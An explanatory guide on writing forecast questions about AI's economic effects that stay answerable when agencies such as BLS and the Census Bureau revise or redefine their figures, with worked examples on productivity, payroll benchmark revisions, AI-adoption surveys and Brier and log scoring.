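# How to write AI forecast questions that survive revised and redefined data

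## How a forecast question is settled, and why a published figure can change

A forecast question asks people to put a probability, such as 30%, on a future event. On a set date, someone looks up what happened and scores the forecasts. Many questions about AI are about economic statistics, because large effects should show up there. If AI lets people produce more in an hour, productivity growth should rise, and if it displaces them, payrolls should shrink. But an official statistic is an estimate, and the agency that publishes it will usually publish a different one later.

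A question's resolution criteria are the written rules for settling it. Metaculus, a forecasting site that collects and scores probabilities from thousands of people, compares the criteria to a legal contract. Two people who read them carefully should agree on what they are predicting. If they don't, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts will mean very little.

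### The parts of a question

Here is an invented question about US labor productivity, which is output per hour worked:

> Will productivity in the US nonfarm business sector grow by 4.0% or more in the third quarter of 2026? The answer is Yes if the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports growth of 4.0% or more from the previous quarter, at an annual rate, in its *Productivity and Costs* release. The first figure the Bureau publishes for the quarter counts, regardless of later revisions. If no figure has appeared by January 31, 2027, the site's administrators will annul the question.

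The threshold is 4.0%, and "or more" means that growth of exactly 4.0% counts as Yes. Such ties are more common than they sound, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the statistical agency of the US Labor Department, calculates growth rates from index numbers with three decimals and rounds them to one. Someone who recalculated the rate from the index could get 3.96% and answer No, when the BLS table shows 4.0% and the answer is Yes.

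The reference period is July to September 2026. The writer also has to specify what that quarter is compared with, because the March issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives growth from the previous quarter, growth from the same quarter a year earlier, and the change in the annual average. Growth from the previous quarter is given at an annual rate, meaning the growth a full year would bring if the quarter's pace continued, so a rise of 1.2% in three months compounds to 4.9%. For the third quarter of 2025, the January issue (2026) put growth at 4.9% on the quarterly measure and 1.9% on the yearly one, so the answer to "Will productivity grow by at least 4%?" would depend on which measure the writer chose.

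The resolution source is the BLS release itself, which newspapers and databases copy. The question's vintage rule is the sentence that makes the first figure count. A vintage is a data series exactly as it stood on a given date, and BLS produces several for every quarter. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) explains that BLS publishes a preliminary estimate within 40 days of the quarter's end, a revised one 30 days later and another 60 days after that, with further changes possible for years.

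The vintage rule decides the answer for the third quarter of 2026. The first published figure was 3.6%. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reported that BLS raised it to 4.9% on December 8. The answer is No under the vintage rule, but without the rule an administrator who looked up the figure in mid-December would answer Yes. A flip is a change of outcome like this one, where the data or the definition changes but the world does not.

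Some forecast questions specify which version of the data counts, and others do not. In 2025 the forecasting site Good Judgment Open opened *For which month will the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) next report* (2025), which asked when BLS would next report 6.5 million or fewer job openings. It used the data "as first reported" and included the sentence "Subsequent revisions will be immaterial." Later the same month the site opened *What will be the annualized, utilization-adjusted Total Factor Productivity (TFP) growth rate* (2025). TFP growth is the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. This question had a source (the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco), a quarter and a closing date, but no rule on which version of the data counts. The crowd's final forecast put 38% on growth between minus 2% and zero, and 29% on growth between zero and 2%. Two thirds of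 the probability therefore lay in the two bands that meet at 0.00%, where a small revision can change the winning band. The site settled on the band above zero.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a clairvoyant could answer the question. This check comes from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist known for studying forecasters. A clairvoyant who could see every future BLS release would find 3.6%, then 4.9%, then any later figures, and could not answer the productivity question without knowing which one counts.

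The deadline matters because agencies can publish late. After a lapse in federal funding in 2025, BLS published its first productivity figure for that year's third quarter on January 8, 2026, 100 days after the quarter ended. A question about that figure with a December deadline would have expired before the figure was published.

Finally, a resolver, which may be a person, a panel or a program, applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and they normally reject any that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle. For a few unusually important questions, the site appoints a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide which outcome fits best. This reduces the risk of a stalemate, but forecasters must then also predict the council's judgment.

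### Where people forecast

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open ask people for probabilities and score the forecasts on accuracy. Metaculus combines forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, and some of its tournaments pay prizes. A Metaculus question can settle on an early result and include an instruction that it be settled again if the final result differs. Metaculus suggests this for elections.

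On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts on an event, and the price serves as the probability. Someone who buys a Yes contract at 20 cents receives a dollar if the exchange settles on Yes and nothing if it settles on No. Once an exchange has paid the winners, it cannot easily take the money back, so it has to choose the right vintage of the data the first time. Because money is at stake, traders also have more reason to dispute an unclear rule.

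Questions put to expert panels often can't be settled. The Clark Center (2025), a University of Chicago center that polls economists, asked its panel whether the benefits of BLS statistics exceed their cost of roughly $610 million a year, and weighted the answers by each economist's confidence. No published figure will show which economists were right. A panel's forecast of a number, such as next year's productivity growth, can be scored, but only once someone has written down which figure counts.

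### What a flip does to a score

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, write it as

b = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

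Suppose a forecaster gave the productivity question a 20% chance of Yes. On the first published figure the answer is No, and the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which is very good. On the December figure the answer is Yes, and the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which is very bad. Averaged over 35 questions, the difference of 0.60 comes to 0.017 per question, the same as the gap that Kučinskas and colleagues reported between the best human forecasters and the best AI models on their test, ForecastBench. A changed answer affects everybody who forecast the question, so it moves the ranking by less than this, but it can still reward whoever was further from the truth as the question writer meant it.

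The Brier score is popular because it rewards honesty. If the true chance of Yes is p, the expected score for a forecast f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so forecasting anything other than p makes the expected score worse.

A missing vintage rule undermines this property in a way that is easy to overlook. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that the first print reaches 4.0% and a 40% chance that the revised figure does, and thinks the resolver is equally likely to use either, the best forecast is 30%. That forecast is honest, but it isn't the probability for either figure, so anyone who reads it as a view on productivity will be misled.

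Scores from different sites are not always on the same scale. For questions with several possible answers, people add up the squared errors over all the answers. With two answers, this gives exactly double the number above, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the scoringrules software manual. Metaculus does not use the Brier score for its rankings. It bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which also rewards honesty but punishes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the points for a forecaster who puts 80% on one side of a yes-or-no question as +68 if that side wins and −132 if it loses. The forecaster above in effect put 80% on No, so the flip changes their score by 200 points.

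### Why agencies change their figures

BLS calculates productivity by dividing an index of output by an index of hours worked, so productivity growth is roughly output growth minus hours growth. BLS takes output from the gross domestic product (GDP) figures of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a Commerce Department agency, and removes government, households, nonprofits and farms. Hours come mostly from a monthly BLS survey of employers. A change in either the output or the hours data changes the productivity figure.

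Some figures change because information arrives late. BLS publishes each month's survey results three times, a month apart, and counts more employers' replies each time. BEA faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its early GDP estimates rest partly on projections and substitute measures, such as heating degree days, which measure how cold the weather was. BEA replaces these with actual data as they arrive. For this reason, it raised its estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, which raised the productivity figure too.

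Seasonal adjustment can also change a published figure. Shops hire staff before Christmas and let them go in January every year. To show the underlying trend, an agency estimates this usual pattern and removes it. Each new year of data alters the estimate, so BLS recalculates the seasonal factors for its jobs figures annually and applies them to the past five years. The figure for an old month can therefore change even if no employer has sent in new data.

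A benchmark revision corrects a survey against a fuller count. Every February, BLS compares its employer survey with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which draws on tax filings and covers about 97% of jobs. As Glaser and colleagues describe, BLS sets the survey's figure for the previous March to the fuller count and spreads the difference in a straight line over the 11 months before. If the survey had 120,000 jobs too many in March, BLS subtracts 10,000 from the April before, 20,000 from May and so on, which lowers job growth by 10,000 in each month from that April through March. From March onward, BLS applies the survey's growth rates to the corrected level, with a new estimate of how many firms opened and closed. In all, 21 months of data change.

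These revisions affect productivity figures a few weeks later. In March 2026, after the benchmark revision and a new round of seasonal adjustment, BLS cut its estimate of growth in hours for the third quarter of 2025 from 0.5% to 0.2%. Output growth stayed at 5.4%, so estimated productivity growth rose from 4.9% to 5.2%. That would have changed the answer to a question with a threshold of 5%.

Agencies also change their definitions and methods. In 1999 BEA widened its definition of output to include software that firms write for their own use, and the measured level of GDP rose significantly, though growth rates changed little. Glaser and colleagues, who studied the quarters from 2000 to 2015, gave this as one reason for not starting their sample earlier. They distinguish revisions in the first months, which mostly replace guesses with data and so bring the figure closer to a fixed quantity,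 from later ones, which come mainly from new methods, sources and concepts and are, in the paper's phrase, "moving the target". A figure published five years later may therefore be a better statistic but a worse answer to the question that people forecast. Question writers also can't wait for a final GDP figure, because BEA never declares one.

### Four events that can change the outcome

Revision is only one of the ways to lose an answer, and it helps to keep four events apart:

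- A revision: the agency publishes a new figure for the same reference period, measuring the same thing.
- A redefinition: the series keeps its name, but the agency changes what it counts or how, which leaves a series break between the old figures and the new.
- A replaced source: the publication in the criteria closes or goes out of date, and the resolver has to turn to another one whose figures may differ.
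- A figure that never appears: the agency skips the reference period or the company stops reporting, and the resolver has to wait, find a substitute, answer No by default or annul the question.

The invented question covers two of these, with a vintage rule for revisions and a deadline for a missing figure. It has no successor clause, which would say what to do about a new source or method. If BLS changed its way of measuring hours before the release, the administrators would have to decide whether the new number counts. Metaculus warns question writers about the unstated assumption that a source will keep measuring in the same way, and lists the failure of that assumption among the reasons for annulling questions.

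## Choosing what to measure and whose figure to use

Before writing the rest of the resolution criteria, a question writer has to decide whether to ask about the world or about a publication. "Did at least 40% of US firms use AI at the end of 2025?" is about the world, while "Did the Census Bureau report that at least 40% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025?" is about a publication. Someone who knew the evidence well could have answered Yes to the first question and No to the second, because the Bureau's figure was 18% and a survey of executives gave 78%.

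### The world or a publication

Readers mostly care about what is happening in the world. For someone planning a retraining program, the Census table matters only as evidence of how many firms use AI. Asking about the published figure also makes forecasters predict both how far AI has spread and how much of that the Bureau's survey will pick up. A forecaster who believes that half of all firms use AI, but knows that the Bureau's figures tend to be too low, should put only a small probability on the Bureau reporting 40%. A reader could easily mistake that small probability for a forecast that AI will spread slowly.

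Nobody directly observes the share of firms using AI. If a question asks for that share without naming a source, the resolver will have to choose an estimate after the forecasts are in, and forecasters will have to guess which one. Researchers can't observe AI use directly either. BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* describes a study by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, who compared the AI use that businesses expected with their actual use six months later and found that the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. "Actual use" here means what businesses later reported in a survey.

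If a regularly published statistic comes close to what readers care about, it is usually better to ask about that statistic, and the writer can explain in the background text what it misses. Asking about the world directly makes sense when nobody publishes the figure, but then the writer has to name who will judge the answer.

Naming an agency does not identify a publication, because one agency can publish several measures of AI use. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) used a Census Bureau household survey to report that 57% of Americans had used AI, though the survey question was whether anyone in the household had used it in the past two months. For businesses, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a usage rate of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. "The Census Bureau reports that most Americans use AI" could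 be true or false depending on which survey the resolver opens.

### Four ways to count AI users

The Bureau's business figure comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses in six groups, and each group receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). About 20,000 businesses replied in each two-week round at the end of 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Federal Reserve, 2026). Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. Before that, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services.

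*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It counted a firm as using AI if the executive ticked at least one technology on a list. The US data came from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which gets about 1,000 replies a month.

Another figure comes from workers. The Real-Time Population Survey is a quarterly survey of individuals that includes questions about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, uses data on what its business customers pay for. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives the share of those customers that spent money on AI in December 2025.

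| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts as using AI | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | US businesses of all sizes, about 20,000 replies a round | Any business function, last two weeks | December 2025 | 18% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | At least one technology on a list | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of firms (US: 78%) |
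| Real-Time Population Survey | US individuals | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% of workers |
| Ramp | Businesses that are Ramp customers | Paying for an AI product or service | December 2025 | 46.6% of those businesses |

With a threshold of 40%, the question would resolve No using the Census figure and Yes using any of the other three, though the worker survey is only 0.7 points above the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it would resolve Yes only using the executive survey. All four figures describe roughly the same few weeks.

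Much of the gap comes from firm size. In the US, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees are under 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. The smaller firms were all close to 23%. If every firm counts equally, the national rate is

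0.95 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%.

If every worker counts equally, it is

0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%.

The same firms' answers therefore support two figures 11 points apart. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026), by Census Bureau researchers, gives a similar pair for the winter of 2025–26: 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

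The 78% for American executives is also weighted, according to Allen, who reads it as roughly the share of the labor force working at firms that use AI. Yotzov and colleagues call it a share of firms. A resolver who accepted that description would use a figure about workers to settle a question about firms.

Weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, and the list of technologies probably explains part of the remaining gap to 78%. The list includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and an executive asked about "AI" in general might not think of a warehouse robot. Text generation with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, was the most common choice, but only 41% of firms in the four countries reported it, so about 28 points of the 69% come from firms that use only other kinds of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among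 Firms* (2026) makes the same point about European statistics, which use a list of eight technologies, and notes that two Census supplements with longer lists also produced higher rates than the Bureau's single question.

Surveys also differ in who answers them. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know best what their firms do, and around 10% of respondents to the Census survey said they did not know whether their business used AI. But Allen suggests that executives may now feel pressure to say they use AI. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

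The worker figure should be lower than an employment-weighted figure for firms, because a firm counts as an AI user even if only a few of its employees use AI. For generative AI alone, Allen puts the worker figure at 41% and the firm figure at 54%. Even within the worker survey, the answer to a question can depend on how the question defines use. In that survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work at all, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week.

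Ramp counts only paying customers, so it misses businesses that rely on free tools, and it thinks its 4.3% figure for Google is too low for that reason. It also misses every business that does not use Ramp. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) opens by stating that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. But that figure comes from a series called "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses" in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database of economic statistics. The share in the Census survey for the same month was about 24%.

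Asking about growth instead of the level doesn't remove the problem. Allen calculated that the Census rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, under the old wording, and that the share of workers using generative AI rose by 31% in the year to November. In percentage points, the worker share rose more, by 9.7 compared with 3.9 for the Census rate. "Will AI adoption grow by more than half in a year?" would have settled as Yes on the Census figure and No on the worker figure.

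### What the Chicago Fed paper chose

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting to predict the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The appendix gives the full wording of the questions, most of which rely on official statistics, usually as they appear on FRED.

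| Outcome | Definition | Resolution source |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Annualized real growth over five years | BEA, via FRED |
| Labor productivity | Annualized growth, nonfarm business | BLS, via FRED |
| Total factor productivity | Annualized growth, private nonfarm business | BLS, via FRED |
| Unemployment | Share of the labor force without a job and looking for one | BLS, via FRED |
| Labor force participation | Share of civilians aged 16 and over, outside institutions, who work or look for work | BLS, via FRED |
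| Jobs by category | Employees in a group of private industries, divided by the labor force | BLS, via FRED |
| Labor share | Share of nonfarm business output that goes to workers | BLS |
| Household income | Median, in 2023 dollars | Census Bureau, via FRED |
| Wealth inequality | Share of wealth that the richest 10% of households own | Our World in Data |
| AI at work | Share of work hours that generative AI assists | A future St. Louis Fed study |
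| AI electricity | Share of US electricity that AI servers use | Credible reports, or at least three experts |

The questions on work hours and electricity show what happens when no regular statistic exists. For work hours, forecasters predicted what a future version of one St. Louis Fed study would estimate. If nobody repeats the study, a panel of experts will pick a substitute. The existing study, based on about 1,000 people, gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4% of hours in late 2024. If the next one also gives a range, the criteria don't specify which number counts. Electricity has no official figure, so that question is about the real-world value, and Karger and colleagues supplied their own estimate of 1.0% for 2024 as a starting point.

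Even carefully written questions can contain small inconsistencies. The wealth question referred to the richest individuals in its headline and the richest households in its details, a mismatch acknowledged in a footnote. The GDP question is about growth between the beginning of 2025 and the beginning of 2030, but its formula divides real GDP in 2030 by real GDP in 2025. If those figures are annual totals, the formula leaves out growth during 2025 and includes growth during 2030. The graph that forecasters saw used a different convention. Its point for January 1, 2025 covered growth from 2020 to 2024, so the matching point for 2030 would cover 2025 to 2029. A recession in 2030 would therefore affect the formula's result but not the graph's 2030 point.

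The appendix has no rule for which vintage a resolver should use if an agency such as BEA revises a figure, although forecasters who thought that human economic activity might end had instructions to enter minus 100% for GDP growth. Only the question on job categories covers a change of definition, by following whatever standards BLS adopts.

Revisions matter more over shorter horizons. If BEA raised its estimate of GDP in the final year by 1% and left the starting year unchanged, annualized growth over five years would rise by about 0.2 points. That is small compared with the 0.8-point gap between the median economist's forecast of 2.5% and the same group's 3.3% under rapid AI progress. But the same revision would add a full point to growth between the fourth quarters of 2025 and 2026, which was the subject of another question in the paper.

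### Tests for a source

The publisher should have a written policy on when and why it changes old figures. BLS has one, with dates, for its jobs and productivity data. If a company publishes an index without such a policy, the writer should assume that past values can change without notice.

It also helps to choose a series whose past versions are archived. FRED normally displays the latest version of a series, so if a question names only FRED, the resolver will see whatever figure is there on the day they look. The St. Louis Fed also runs ALFRED, a companion database that holds series as they stood on past dates. The 14 Ramp series arrived on FRED only recently, so a writer should check whether ALFRED has earlier versions of them before relying on it.

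A release calendar lets the writer set a sensible deadline. The Census Bureau publishes its business survey every second Thursday at 10 a.m. The executive survey is harder to plan around, since the Atlanta Fed had asked American executives its AI questions only once by the end of 2025, although Yotzov and colleagues intend to repeat them twice a year from 2026. A government shutdown can disrupt even a fixed schedule. The 2025 federal shutdown that delayed the productivity figures also stopped the Bureau from collecting data for its business survey between October 1 and November 13, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

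It is hard to find a stable definition for anything about AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order on September 29 for agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The Census Bureau then began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI, and changed the examples in the question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table by a consultant who tracks the survey, puts AI use at 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The new wording doesn't seem to have moved the total much, but two readings can't rule out an effect of half a point, which would have been enough to decide a question with a threshold of 25%.

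The Bureau also draws a new sample of businesses every year. When it did so in July 2026, the reported rate rose from 21.5% to 21.8%, in line with the trend. Ramp's sample is its own customers, so its figure can change when Ramp signs up a different kind of business, even if no business changes its use of AI.

The publisher should have nothing to gain from the outcome. Ramp sells services to the businesses it counts, and its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, had argued publicly for nearly a year that the Census figures were too low. He had a point, since the Census Bureau's own interviews found that businesses were misunderstanding the old question. But Ramp has publicly taken a side and is free to change how it calculates its index, and a forecaster can't tell in advance whether it will.

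A government department can overrule its statistical agency's choice of methods. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the Bureau from adding random noise to its data to protect respondents' privacy. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) describes a session where audience members objected that the order had bypassed the public and expert review that usually precedes a change of this size. The Census survey is still the safer source for a question about the share of US businesses using AI, but a writer who relies on it should expect the method to change before the question closes.

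## How far US job figures are revised

The monthly change in nonfarm payrolls, the number of jobs gained or lost outside farming, is an obvious choice for questions about AI and jobs. It comes from the BLS survey of employers. BLS keeps a public table of the first three figures for every month since 1979, so a question writer can check how far the number is usually revised before choosing a threshold.

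### From first print to tax records

In February 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added 143,000 jobs in January. It lowered the gain to 125,000 in March and to 111,000 in April. BLS next revised the figure on February 11, 2026, when the January issue of *The Employment Situation* (2026) showed a loss of 48,000. A resolver asked whether employment rose in January 2025 would have answered Yes before that day and No afterwards.

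The first three figures differ mainly because some of the about 119,000 businesses and government agencies surveyed each month reply late. *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (Pinheiro and Quinlan, 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary, reports response rates of just above 55% for the first figure, 91% for the second and 93% for the third. BLS then normally leaves the month's figure unchanged until the next benchmark revision against unemployment-insurance tax records.

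That last step lowered the January 2025 figure by 159,000 jobs. BLS had found that its March 2025 job count was 862,000 too high, and spreading that error evenly over 12 months accounts for 72,000 of the 159,000. Most of the rest must come from the new seasonal factors, which have a large effect in January because payrolls fall by nearly 3 million before adjustment.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the first and third estimates have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs since 2003, ignoring the sign. The average change is 33,000 from the first estimate to the second and 34,000 from the second to the third, so the two partly cancel out. Later revisions change the figures further. Pinheiro and Quinlan compared the first estimate for each month since 1980 with the current figure. In half of those months, the current figure is either more than 58,000 below the first estimate or more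 than 67,000 above it.

Forecasters often can't ignore the direction of revisions within a single year, even though the average revision from first to third print since 2003, with the signs included, is only +8,000. In 2021, BLS revised eleven of the twelve months up. From January to November 2025, it revised down every month that had both a first and a third print, by 57,000 on average. The largest cut was to June, which went from a gain of 147,000 in the first print to 14,000 in the second and a loss of 13,000 in the third. BLS published the 14,000 figure in August, along with a cut of 125,000 to May. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner that month and alleged, without evidence, that the agency had rigged its data.

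A small revision can also change a question's answer. For September 2026, BLS first published a gain of 29,000 jobs, raised it to 60,000 in November, and cut it to 3,000 on December 4. The answer to "Did employers add at least 50,000 jobs in September 2026?" has gone from No to Yes and back to No, although the third figure is only 26,000 below the first.

Writers who choose the third print should be careful with November, because that month's third print comes out in February with the benchmark revision and includes the new seasonal factors. For November 2021, the second print was 249,000 and the third was 647,000. Before seasonal adjustment, the revision was 47,000, so nearly all of the jump came from a new estimate of the usual seasonal pattern of hiring.

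All three published estimates come from a sample, so none is the true figure. BLS gives a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 122,000 for the monthly change, more than twice the usual revision. The latest figure, a loss of 6,000 jobs in November 2026, is consistent with anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. The BLS table can settle a question about whether payrolls fell that month, but it gives very little evidence about whether employers really cut jobs.

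### The annual benchmark revision

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announces a preliminary estimate of each benchmark revision in late summer and includes the final revision in its figures the following February. Its *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark* list both back to 2000. CES, or Current Employment Statistics, is the formal name of the employer survey.

| March of | Preliminary revision | Final revision | Final, as a share of employment |
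|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −150,000 | −81,000 | −0.1% |
| 2017 | +95,000 | +135,000 | +0.1% |
| 2018 | +43,000 | −16,000 | under 0.05% |
| 2019 | −501,000 | −489,000 | −0.3% |
| 2020 | −173,000 | −121,000 | −0.1% |
| 2021 | −166,000 | −7,000 | under 0.05% |
| 2022 | +462,000 | +506,000 | +0.3% |
| 2023 | −306,000 | −187,000 | −0.1% |
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −0.4% |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −0.5% |
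| 2026 | −79,000 | due February 2027 | |

The annual revision has averaged 0.2% of employment over ten years, ignoring the sign. Of about 158 million payroll jobs, that is roughly 317,000, or 26,000 for each month of the year the revision covers. The revisions for 2024 and 2025 were two to three times that size.

Pinheiro and Quinlan tested whether the large recent revisions mean that the survey has changed. They found no break in the series of revisions from 1980 to 2025, or in the longer series starting in 1965. The 2025 revision was 0.54% of employment, just outside the ±0.5% range that BLS has treated as normal. They also found that past benchmark revisions help to predict later ones, though the link has been weaker in recent years. A forecaster therefore has some reason to adjust a forecast in the direction of the last revision, but the paper doesn't show how much this would improve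 accuracy.

Forecasters who were too confident of another very large cut after the previous two would have done badly on the March 2026 revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated an overcount of only 79,000 jobs. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) suggests two possible reasons: BLS has changed its methods, and employers have been doing so little hiring and firing that the monthly count may be easier to get right. One year's figure is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

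Even the sign of the March 2026 revision is uncertain. In nine of the past ten years, the final revision was higher than the preliminary one, and in three of those years the gap was more than 79,000. If the final revision is higher by that much again, it will be positive. The sign changed in 2018, when a preliminary gain of 43,000 became a final loss of 16,000. A question asking whether BLS will revise March 2026 employment down is therefore much less settled than the August announcement makes it look.

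The final revision can also have several values. For March 2025, BLS published −862,000 before seasonal adjustment and −898,000 after it. A third figure, −861,000, accounts for some jobs that BLS had moved from central banking to commercial banking. The answer to "Will the final revision be larger than 880,000?" therefore depends on seasonal adjustment. BLS also excluded about 83,200 taxi and limousine jobs in the tax records from the calculation, a number equal to almost a tenth of the revision.

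Questions about records have the same weakness. American Action Forum describes the preliminary revision of 911,000 as the largest on record, but the final figure of 862,000 is smaller than the 902,000 jobs that BLS subtracted from its March 2009 count.

### A year of job growth

Suppose a question asked whether the US would add more than 100,000 jobs a month, on average, in the year to March 2025. Before the benchmark revision, BLS estimated that there were 157,517,000 jobs in March 2024 and 159,275,000 in March 2025. That is a gain of 1,758,000, or 146,500 a month, so the answer is Yes.

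In September 2025 BLS announced a preliminary revision of −911,000, or about 75,900 a month. This lowers the monthly figure from 146,500 to 70,600, as reported in the Economic Policy Institute's *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* (2025), and changes the answer to No. The final revision, after seasonal adjustment, gives about 72,000, so the answer stays No. However, BLS did not change its official series until February, so anyone who looked up the figures between September and February would still have calculated 146,500 and answered Yes.

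The first prints for those 12 months average 182,000, and the third prints average 157,000. The average had slipped to 146,500 by the time BLS announced the benchmark revision. With a threshold of 150,000, the outcome would have flipped before anybody compared the survey with tax records. The institute nevertheless called 146,500 BLS's initial estimate, and Axios' *Job market cracks are bigger than they originally looked* (2025) described the figure after the benchmark revision as half of what BLS first reported.

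BLS revised the total for calendar year 2025 by an even larger proportion. Until February 2026, it estimated a gain of 584,000 jobs, or about 49,000 a month. The January 2026 report cut this to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month. Two thirds of the cut fell in January to March, the only months of 2025 that the March 2025 benchmark revision covered directly. The rest came from new seasonal factors and a new estimate of how many firms had opened and closed.

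The first figures that BLS published for each month of 2025 add up to a third total, about 1.2 million. If a question about the year's job growth says only that the first published figure counts, its resolver could defend either that sum or 584,000, the first total published for the whole year. "Will the US add at least a million jobs in 2025?" would resolve Yes using the sum and No using the annual total.

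The 181,000 figure will change again, because the March 2026 benchmark revision will alter every month from April 2025 onward. If the final revision matches the preliminary estimate, it will take about 59,000 more jobs off the 2025 figure, not counting any change in the seasonal factors.

BLS spreads a benchmark revision evenly across the months of the benchmark year, so the revised monthly pattern is partly an assumption. Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* (2026) used separate BLS data on growing and shrinking firms to argue that job growth was probably lower than reported in the second and third quarters of 2025 and higher in the fourth. The benchmark will still lower job growth in each of those months by about 7,000. The answer to a question about which quarter had the weakest job growth therefore depends partly on this convention.

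### Industries move more than the total

People looking for early signs that AI is replacing workers often watch the information sector, which includes software publishing, film, telecoms and data processing. It has just under 3 million jobs, and its figures are much less reliable than the national total. From 2014 to 2024, its benchmark revisions averaged 1.8% of employment, ignoring the sign, according to the industry table in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). The average for all nonfarm jobs over the same years was about 0.1%.

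The last three revisions for the sectors with many office jobs, and for two others that move a lot, were as follows.

| Sector | March 2024, final | March 2025, preliminary | March 2026, preliminary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm | −598,000 (−0.4%) | −911,000 (−0.6%) | −79,000 (−0.1%) |
| Information | −63,000 (−2.1%) | −67,000 (−2.3%) | +87,000 (+3.0%) |
| Professional and business services | −380,000 (−1.7%) | −158,000 (−0.7%) | −76,000 (−0.3%) |
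| Financial activities | −76,000 (−0.8%) | −39,000 (−0.4%) | +85,000 (+0.9%) |
| Transportation and warehousing | +65,000 (+1.0%) | +7,000 (+0.1%) | +135,000 (+2.0%) |
| Retail trade | −126,000 (−0.8%) | −126,000 (−0.8%) | −155,000 (−1.0%) |

The total in the 2026 column barely changed because large errors in different sectors cancelled out. This was one of the easiest years in a decade for a question about all payrolls, but one of the hardest for a question about the information sector.

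If the final revision for the information sector matches the preliminary one, BLS will add about 7,000 jobs to the sector's monthly change for each month from April 2025 through March 2026. Published figures show the sector lost 6,000 jobs in October 2025, 5,000 in November and 2,000 in December. All three losses would then become gains, unless the seasonal factors change much. The answer to "Did information employment fall in the fourth quarter of 2025?" would change from Yes to No, and forecasters could no longer cite those losses as evidence of AI displacement.

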